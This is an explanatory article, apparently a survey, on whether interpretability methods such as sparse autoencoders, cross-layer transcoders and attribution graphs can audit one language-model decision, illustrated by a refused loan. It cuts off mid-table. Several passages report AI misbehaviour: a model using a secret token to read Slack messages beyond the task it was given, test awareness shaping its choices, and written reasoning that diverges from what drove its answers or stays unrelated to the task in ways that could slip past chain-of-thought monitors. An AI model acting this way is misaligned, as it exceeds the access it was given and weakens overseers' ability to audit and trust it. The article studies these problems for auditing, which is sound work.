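# Can a language model's reasoning be traced well enough to audit a single decision?

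## What it means to audit a single decision

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a prompt, produces one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produced the rules it uses to pick each token. The algorithm adjusted billions of numbers until the program predicted text well and, later, until its answers scored well with human or automatic graders. A developer can therefore see every number behind an answer and still not know why the model gave it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn this arithmetic into steps a person can follow, and auditing is one use they have in mind.

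Suppose a bank gives a model an applicant's file and asks for one word, "approve" or "deny". The model answers "deny", and the applicant wants to know why. "Why" could mean at least three questions, and each needs different evidence.

One question is which inputs mattered. The bank can mostly answer this without examining the model's internals, by changing a line of the file, running the model again and checking whether the decision changes. But if a low income and a large debt would each be enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone won't change the decision, and an auditor who tests them only separately could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Still, the bank can learn a lot by testing enough variations.

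An auditor may also want to know which internal steps led from the inputs to the output. Suppose a model refuses a loan but approves it when only the postcode is changed. The model may have used the postcode to estimate local house prices, and so the value of the collateral, or to guess the applicant's ethnicity. The difference matters a great deal to anyone judging the refusal, but it lies inside the model, and the rerun gives the same result either way.

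An auditor also needs to know whether a hidden consideration played a part, meaning something that shaped the output but appears neither in the file nor in the model's stated reasons. The model might have internally registered the file as a test and answered "deny" because caution tends to score well in tests. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already looks for this. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company scored it for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus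 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. That gap is serious for an audit of one decision, because a consideration can be present, and even connected to a choice, when the model would have made the same choice without it.

Showing that a hidden consideration influenced a decision is also easier than showing that none did. An auditor can show influence by finding one well-tested path from the consideration to the output, but ruling out any hidden influence requires accounting for everything that could have affected the answer.

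### One decision or the whole model

Much auditing research is about whole models rather than single decisions. Researchers try to determine whether a model has, anywhere in its range of behavior, an aim that its developers did not intend. A tool that works for one of these tasks will not necessarily work for the other.

Suppose the bank's model has a quirk that makes it refuse anyone whose employer is on a certain list. An auditor traces the refusal of an applicant whose employer is not on the list and correctly finds that it came from her debts. This explanation is true and complete, but it doesn't reveal the quirk. If a different team discovers the quirk, they still can't tell a second applicant, who is deep in debt and works for a listed employer, whether his debts or his employer caused his refusal.

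Misbehavior can be so rare that even a perfect explanation of one randomly chosen task would almost certainly reveal none. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the new model that September, OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of them, about one in 1,600, for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. That count doesn't explain why Astra misbehaved in any of the 34. In one, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra may have treated the request as permission, or it may have given permission no weight at all.

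### Why the written reasoning is not enough

Current models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The easiest way to audit a decision is to read this text, but the case for relying on this method became noticeably weaker in 2026.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The finding should also apply to Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to all users, because the two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also found that, with written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about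 tenfold.

OpenAI also measured how much a reader can learn from the reasoning Astra does write. In some of these tests, the experimenters change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. A second model, the monitor, then reads only the prompt and the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer, which is close to what the loan applicant wants to know. Across the full set of tests, the monitor did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and quite often little or none. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared the two models on long reasoning of equal length.

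The gap between the model's stated reasons and what influenced its answers did not close everywhere. In a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of it. The shift appeared in the distribution of answers over many runs, so it would be hard to identify in any single run. A bank could face the same problem if an applicant's postcode tipped a decision towards refusal but the written explanation was a sensible paragraph about debt ratios.

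A chain of thought is also weak evidence of how a model reached an answer if the model can freely control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this control by giving its models exam questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain key words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one case, Astra was asked to name the official nicknamed "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

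Training can make a decision harder to audit if graders reward or penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, because it may remove the mention of a bad motive without removing the motive. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that doing this by accident matters because people might take poor behavior for an honest mistake when the reasoning was misleading. Redwood, a safety research group, adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report. Grading pressure is probably not what affected Astra's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind, and was still investigating why the model's control over its reasoning had grown.

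The chain of thought is still useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors limited to the model's actions, and many of the worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so if a task needs long written working, that working should still appear in the chain of thought. But a one-word verdict on a loan file may not need any. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", and the main place left to look is the model's internal computation.

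### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. This vector passes through dozens of layers, each with two parts that read from it and add to it.

Attention moves information between positions. At the position where the answer is due, an attention head weights each position up to that point and brings over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. This is how an income figure near the top of the file can affect a word at the bottom. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and, roughly speaking, passes the result on only if it is large enough. Attention and the MLP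 both add their output to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that every layer added.

At the last position the model converts this final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which means that the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits:

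P(deny) / P(approve) = e^(logit of deny − logit of approve)

A gap of 2 makes "deny" about 7.4 times as likely as "approve". The applicant's "why" can now be restated fairly precisely as "what pushed this gap up?" Because the stream is a sum, an auditor can start by measuring how much each layer contributed to the gap, but "layer 31 contributed a lot" is not a reason anyone could contest.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

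The obvious next step is to go down to the neurons and work out what each one responds to. This mostly disappoints, because many neurons are polysemantic: the same neuron might respond to legal French, to dates and to something about boats. The standard explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and in the simplest model each feature has its own direction in the vector. The vector is then a sum,

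h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and wᵢ is its direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap, and reading off one feature picks up a bit of the others.

A network can store two features in one dimension with only occasional errors because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose two features are usually zero and occasionally positive, and the network stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. A neuron that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero recovers f₁ correctly unless both features are present. As the features get rarer, the share of the variation in f₁ that this neuron misses shrinks toward zero, while a purely linear reading always misses at least half.

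Shi and colleagues caution that neurons can look mixed even when no features overlap, because the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, since the neuron is the wrong unit to read in either case. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes two responses, which are to extract the features from the compressed vectors or to design networks that have less reason to compress. Auditing a model that a bank already uses requires the first approach.

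### Dictionaries of concepts

The best-known extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers record a model's activations (the vectors it computes) at one place, say the residual stream after layer 12, over a very large amount of text. They then train a small separate network to rebuild each vector from a long list of learned directions while using only a few of them at a time. In the usual version, training minimizes

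‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, the f's say how strongly the SAE uses each direction (none can be negative), and λ sets the price of using them. A low price gives a more accurate copy, and a high price gives a shorter list. The result works like a dictionary. A vector of 4,000 unreadable numbers might become 60 active entries out of 50,000, and researchers label an entry by looking at the passages where it is most active. These learned entries also go by the name of features, although whether they match the features the network really uses is something researchers have to check.

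That check is hard because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature with a good description in words need not be one the network uses. They also cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE can also split one of the network's features into several entries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had already listed the limits of such dictionaries among the unsolved problems. Under the grading that Shi and colleagues propose, finding information in a vector supports only a weak claim, and a strong claim about the network's computation requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

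Even a perfect SAE would not show which internal steps the model took. The dictionary for layer 12 might have an active entry for "poor district", and the separate dictionary for layer 13 might have one for "likely to default". The first entry may have led to the second, or attention may have brought the default signal over from the line about debts, and the two entries may only happen to be active together. An MLP full of mixed neurons sits between the two dictionaries, and how each neuron responds to "poor district" depends on its other inputs at that moment. The auditor could delete the first entry and see whether the second weakens, but this would measure only the overall effect for one of a great many pairs of entries, and it would not show the route through the neurons.

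Transcoders address this gap. An SAE reconstructs a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using only a few features at a time. The transcoder is a readable, approximate substitute for the layer's computation. Each feature has one direction that it reads from the residual stream and one that it writes back, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds into the next.

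## How a trace of one output is built

Suppose a "poor district" feature in layer 12 is active on the bank's loan file, and a "likely to default" feature reads the residual stream in layer 20. Once transcoders replace the MLP layers, an auditor can calculate how strongly the first feature affects the second by multiplying a few numbers. If she does this for every pair of active features between the prompt and the word "deny", she gets a map of the computation called an attribution graph.

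Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did the groundwork. Others had proposed transcoders without exploring them, and these three trained them on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder imitates one MLP layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that the MLP reads, z lists how active each feature is, and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The direction that a feature reads is its row of W_enc, and the direction it writes is its column of W_dec. If feature i sits in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct push on j at the same token position is

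zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that i writes and eⱼ is the direction that j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can learn something about a feature before looking at any text. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would feed one feature most strongly. The top of the list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

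### Features that write to many layers

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this into a full method for tracing single outputs. Their main change was to the transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ, y(ℓ) the real output of the MLP there, and ŷ(ℓ) the CLT's copy of that output. Then

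a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The copy of layer 3's output, for example, adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there.

Training adjusts all the layers together to keep the sum of two quantities small:

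reconstruction loss = ‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖² + … + ‖ŷ(L) − y(L)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × the sum, over all features i in all layers, of tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

These play the same roles as the two terms in an SAE's training, except that the penalty on a feature no longer grows in proportion to its strength. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at one. If the expression in brackets is 3, tanh gives 0.995, and doubling the expression to 6 adds almost nothing. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, and an important feature can be as strong as necessary with little extra penalty. ‖Wᵢ‖ is the combined length of all the vectors that feature i writes. Without it, training could shrink the penalty by making the CLT's activations tiny and its written vectors huge.

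Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for two models. The CLTs for a small research model with 18 layers had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total, and those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, had up to 30 million. The largest CLTs were trained on about 3 billion tokens of text for the small model and 16 billion for Haiku. They had an average of 88 active features per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku, so a reader can ignore the millions of features that are inactive at each token.

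A CLT lets each feature write to many layers because models repeat information across layers. In many models the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, and older information fades by comparison unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT graph reduced all of them to features in layer 1. With 10 million features of each type, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Short paths are easier for an auditor to read, and they are less likely to have a missing feature, which can make the rest of the path impossible to follow.

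But the shortcut can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so it is too simple if the original model also works this way.

CLTs are also bigger than per-layer transcoders. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a CLT for L layers needs L encoder matrices and L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need L of each. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a CLT needs 170 matrices and per-layer transcoders need 34. That gives the CLT five times as many parameters for the same number of features. At 60 layers the ratio would be nearly 16. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would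 take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features.

The rest of the method works with either type, and with plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replicates one of the CLT case studies using neurons, with similar results. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. Across 13 open-source transcoders, such copies made up roughly half of the active features in late layers. So neurons may be a better unit than their reputation suggests, at least when they are strongly active. At weaker activations they are still more mixed than transcoder features, and they miss fine detail. When the researchers looked for units that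 respond to particular two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

### Matching the model on one prompt

Swapping every MLP layer for CLT features produces a replacement model. Attention works as usual, but small errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, and the errors build up. The best replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. An auditor has to explain the "deny" that the bank's model gave, so a replacement model that might well have answered "approve" is of little use to her.

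Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then hold two things constant at the recorded values. One is the attention pattern, meaning the weights with which each head mixes information from earlier positions. The other is a set of divisors used in normalization. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size by dividing it by a number that it computes from the vector itself, and the local model reuses the recorded number. Finally, at every layer and every token position, the researchers add an error term,

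error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

which is whatever the CLT got wrong there.

With these changes, the local model has to give the same output as the original. At the first layer, both models start from the same token vectors and use the same attention weights, so the CLT receives the same input as the original MLP. The CLT contributes ŷ(1) and the error term contributes y(1) − ŷ(1), which add up to y(1), the original MLP's output. The next layer therefore starts from the same vector in both models, and the same reasoning applies at each later layer up to the logits.

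The error terms guarantee the match, so it is no evidence of the CLT's quality. Even a CLT with random weights would match perfectly, because large error terms would correct its output. The match also doesn't show that the CLT reaches the answer by the original model's mechanism, which researchers have to test separately. And it holds only for the recorded input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the error terms are specific to that input. If the bank raises the applicant's income in the file and runs the model again, the auditor has to record new attention patterns and errors and build a new graph.

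Holding so much constant makes the local model almost entirely linear. One feature now affects the next only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, except for the threshold inside each feature. The drawback is that the graph shows what information attention moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to that position.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt. A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position, so a feature can appear several times in a graph. An error node holds the error term for one layer and position, and has no incoming edges and no interpretation. An output node stands for a candidate next token. The open-source version of the method, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes output nodes for the most likely tokens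 until their combined probability reaches 95%, with a maximum of ten.

An edge gives the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, which is how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. It is "virtual" because the original model has no such connection stored anywhere. Researchers calculate it from the vectors that the source writes and the direction that the target reads:

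w(s→t) = the sum, over layers ℓ, of d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J(ℓ) accounts for everything that can happen to a vector between the source and the target. The vector can stay in the residual stream at the same position, or attention heads can carry it to a later position in one or more hops. Each hop multiplies the vector by the head's matrix and by the recorded attention weight. If a head at the end of the loan file gives the postcode a weight of 0.25, it copies a quarter of what it would copy from the postcode at a weight of 1.

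Embedding and error nodes have the same kind of edges. These nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the calculation uses their own vector in place of the source's activation and the vectors it writes.

The edges into a feature add up exactly. A feature's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying its threshold, and for any feature t,

pre-activation of t = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + A(s₃→t) + …

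with one term for every node that feeds it. This follows from how the residual stream works. The vector that t reads is a sum of everything that the tokens, the earlier features and the error terms have written. To get its pre-activation, t takes the dot product of that vector with the direction it reads, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each of these smaller products is one edge. Some can be negative: a feature for a long record of repaid loans might have a negative edge to "likely to default".

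Output nodes work the same way, except that the number at the end is a logit. An auditor of the bank's model can also use circuit-tracer to trace the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "deny" minus the logit of "approve".

Software finds all the edges into one node with a single backward pass, the routine also used in training to calculate how a result depends on everything before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that repeating this for each node took from a few seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, to a minute or two for the 14B version. Those graphs were limited to the 7,500 most influential features.

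### A graph small enough to check by hand

Imagine a loan file in which only one token matters, the postcode. It feeds a feature F1, "poor district". F1 feeds F2, "likely to default", and F2 feeds the output "deny". There are two error nodes, one feeding F2 and one feeding the output. Suppose that the virtual weight from F1 to F2 is 0.6, that the one from F2 to the output is 0.7, and that both features are above their thresholds. The sums might be:

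F1 = 4.0 (postcode) = 4.0

F2 = 4.0 × 0.6 (F1) + 0.6 (error) = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0

deny = 3.0 × 0.7 (F2) + 0.9 (error) = 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0

An error node therefore supplies 0.2 of F2's input (0.6 out of 3.0), and another supplies 0.3 of the output's input. The postcode's influence on the output is the product of the shares along the whole path, 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The error at F2 has an influence of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the error at the output has an influence of 0.3. These three influences add up to 1 because everything that reaches the output starts at either a token or an error node.

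The auditor has found a path from the postcode to the refusal through a node that represents the district's poverty. But 44% of the influence on "deny" starts at nodes that nobody can interpret. Those nodes might represent something harmless, more effects of the postcode, or the applicant's ethnicity.

The graph also doesn't fully determine what would happen if she switched F1 off. F2 would still receive 0.6 from its error node. If F2's threshold is 0.5, it stays weakly active and the output falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.32. If the threshold is 1, F2 switches off and the output falls to 0.9. The edges are the same in both cases, so although they break down the original run exactly, they are only a guide to what would happen in other runs.

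### Pruning the graph

Real graphs are far too large to read. With about a hundred active features at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph down by estimating how much each node influences the output, much as in the toy example. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, then the total influence of every node on every other is

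B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct edges, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. The series comes to an end because edges never run backwards through the model.

The researchers then keep the smallest set of nodes that holds about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges between those nodes that hold about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the number of edges to one five-hundredth, and loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explained. They chose both thresholds by hand, and the choice changes the graph a lot. For another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

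Pruning can make a trace look more complete than it is. In the toy graph, F2 has an influence of 0.70, F1 and the postcode have 0.56 each, and the error nodes have 0.30 and 0.14, for a total of 2.26. F2, F1 and the postcode together account for 1.82, just over 80% of the total, so pruning at the usual threshold removes both error nodes. The auditor then sees an unbroken chain from the postcode to "deny", although 44% of the influence came from elsewhere. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors so that pruning doesn't inflate the score, but someone who looks only at the picture won't see what was removed.

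Ignoring the signs also means that a node counts as influential whether it strongly promoted or suppressed the output. This is useful in an audit, since an applicant may want to know what counted in her favor and why it wasn't enough. But the reader has to check the sign of each edge before calling something a reason for the refusal.

### Naming and grouping the features

The remaining nodes are identified only by number. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to a particular word or a set of similar words. Many features in late layers are also easy because they make the model more likely to produce a particular token, and they get labels like "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen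 and colleagues sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can be wrong as well. In an addition task, the researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labeling features from example passages alone. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it really responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for fuzzier concepts, such as the many shades of refusal. Loan files contain many such concepts. Features for "poor district" and "district where many immigrants live" might be active on much the same passages, and it matters a great deal to an audit which label is chosen.

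Several features often do nearly the same thing, so researchers group them into supernodes. In the "DAG" prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They can be grouped because only the word's initial D matters here, and all three feed the same later nodes. The grouping depends on the prompt and on the researchers' judgment. In a trace of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique that reduces the human labor.

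### How a small model wrote "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG)". The organization is fictional, so the model could hardly have memorized its acronym. The model has to produce all three letters at once because "DAG" is a single token in its vocabulary.

After grouping, the graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word are active at that word's position, and attention carries their output to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, the path from "Analytics" leads to a feature labeled "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. That feature feeds a group labeled "say DA_", which also depends on "Digital".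 This group feeds "say DAG", which raises the logit of the final token. All of these "say" features are in layer 13 or later. The words also have direct edges to the output, which run through attention alone.

Besides identifying the three letters, the model has to produce an acronym and account for the N that is already there. The graph contains one group of features for being inside an acronym and another for following an N at the start of one. Both groups make the output more likely.

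The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to, and the method does not cover this. When they suppressed the features for the other words in the original model, the matching letter features weakened, as expected from the graph.

The diagram answers "which internal steps led to this output?" much better than "layer 13 contributed a lot" does. But the researchers say they often leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition task, and they don't measure how much of the output the remaining parts can explain. This does no harm in a paper about acronyms, but in an audit of a refused loan it gives whoever draws the diagram a lot of discretion, because a feature that is active on every loan file can look like background and still be a reason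 why the bank turns people down.

### Tools for building graphs

Until May 2025, Anthropic was the only organization that could easily do all this. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship program led the work on a public version, the circuit-tracer library, with Decode Research. Given a prompt and an open model that already has transcoders, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labeling and lets the user change features to see what happens. People who don't write code can use it through the Neuronpedia website. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have worked together to replicate and extend the original results.

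The harder part is getting the transcoders. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists ready-made transcoders for several open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. They include per-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. If nobody has published transcoders for a model, somebody has to train them first. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for this, *CLT-Forge*, which passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer to build the graphs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to around 4.

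All of these tools need access to the model's weights, so if the bank uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT, it depends on the developer to trace a refusal. If it ran an open model, it could do the tracing itself, though that model would probably be much smaller than the best ones available.

The tools have also started to extend the original method. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention as well as transcoder features.

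## How much of the computation the trace leaves out

In the toy graph of the refused loan, 44% of the influence on "deny" started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Researchers have two main ways to measure how much a graph of a real model leaves out. They can remove the error nodes and see how often the replacement model still gives the original model's answer, or keep them and calculate how much of the graph's influence starts there. Neither measurement covers attention, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and some answers depend almost entirely on what the model attended to.

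### Running the replacement model without corrections

The 50% match rate of the best replacement for the 18-layer model comes from a fairly hard test. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit filters out obvious continuations, so the replacement would probably match more often on ordinary text. But a disputed loan is unlikely to be an obvious case, so the harder passages are more relevant to an audit.

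The replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's only 50% of the time, even though the CLT reproduced most of what the MLPs wrote, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% averaged over layers. The match rate is this low because errors compound. During training, the CLT receives only residual streams from the original model. When the replacement model runs on its own, the first CLT layer's output is slightly off, so the next layer's features receive a vector that the original model would not have produced. These features add more error, partly because they weren't trained on such inputs, and the following layer's input is further off. After 17 layers, the accumulated error can easily change the most likely token.

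For Claude 3.5 Haiku the reconstruction error was 21.7%, nearly twice as high, although the CLT had three times as many features.

The error also varies a lot between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With ten active features allowed per token in every layer, the CLT missed about 5–12% of the variation in the MLP outputs in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. The more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers, so a step like the one from "poor district" to "likely to default" may happen in the layers where the trace leaves out the most.

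Zhuo and colleagues' method sets a single budget of 360 active features per token for the whole model and keeps the strongest features, whichever layer they are in. The middle layers average 12 to 14 features each and the last layer fewer than one. This lowers the average share of variation missed only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%.

Larger CLTs help too, though slowly. In the same experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the missed share by about 11%, and doubling the number active at once lowered it by about 9%. If these trends continued, halving the missed share would take about 76 times as many features or about 200 times as many active ones. In the second case, the auditor would have over 70,000 active features to look at for every token.

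### Two scores for a graph

The other measurements use the attribution graph, including its error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the toy graph, the score is 0.56, the share that starts at the postcode.

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. Let f(v) be the share of node v's input that comes from tokens and features, and let b(v) be the influence of v on the output, with the output itself counted as 1. Then

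completeness = sum of b(v) × f(v) / sum of b(v)

In the toy graph, all of F1's input comes from the postcode, 80% of F2's comes from F1, and 70% of the output's comes from F2. The score is therefore

(0.56 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 0.8 + 1.00 × 0.7) / (0.56 + 0.70 + 1.00) = 1.82 / 2.26 ≈ 0.81

This follows the convention, stated by Zhuo and colleagues, that only nodes with incoming edges count. If a program also counted the postcode and the error nodes, and gave them the maximum score because they have no unexplained input, the same graph would instead score about 0.87.

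The completeness and replacement scores differ because completeness gives partial credit for nodes whose input is only partly explained. In a chain of features where each node gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. But over five such steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence passes entirely through features, so the replacement score is 0.59.

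Path length therefore matters a great deal. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a CLT with 10 million features and per-layer transcoders with the same number have similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which probably accounts for much of the difference in replacement scores.

The replacement score matters most to an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden consideration, because one could enter through an error node at any step. But the score treats everything in an error node as unexplained, even if the model computed it from the postcode shown elsewhere in the graph, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the model's reasons are hidden.

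### Current figures, and why they are hard to compare

The scores that researchers have published since then look better at first sight:

| Source of the graphs | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT example | 18-layer research model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |
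| Probe prompting, whole graphs | Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Probe prompting, after grouping | Gemma 2 2B | 0.54 | 0.83 |

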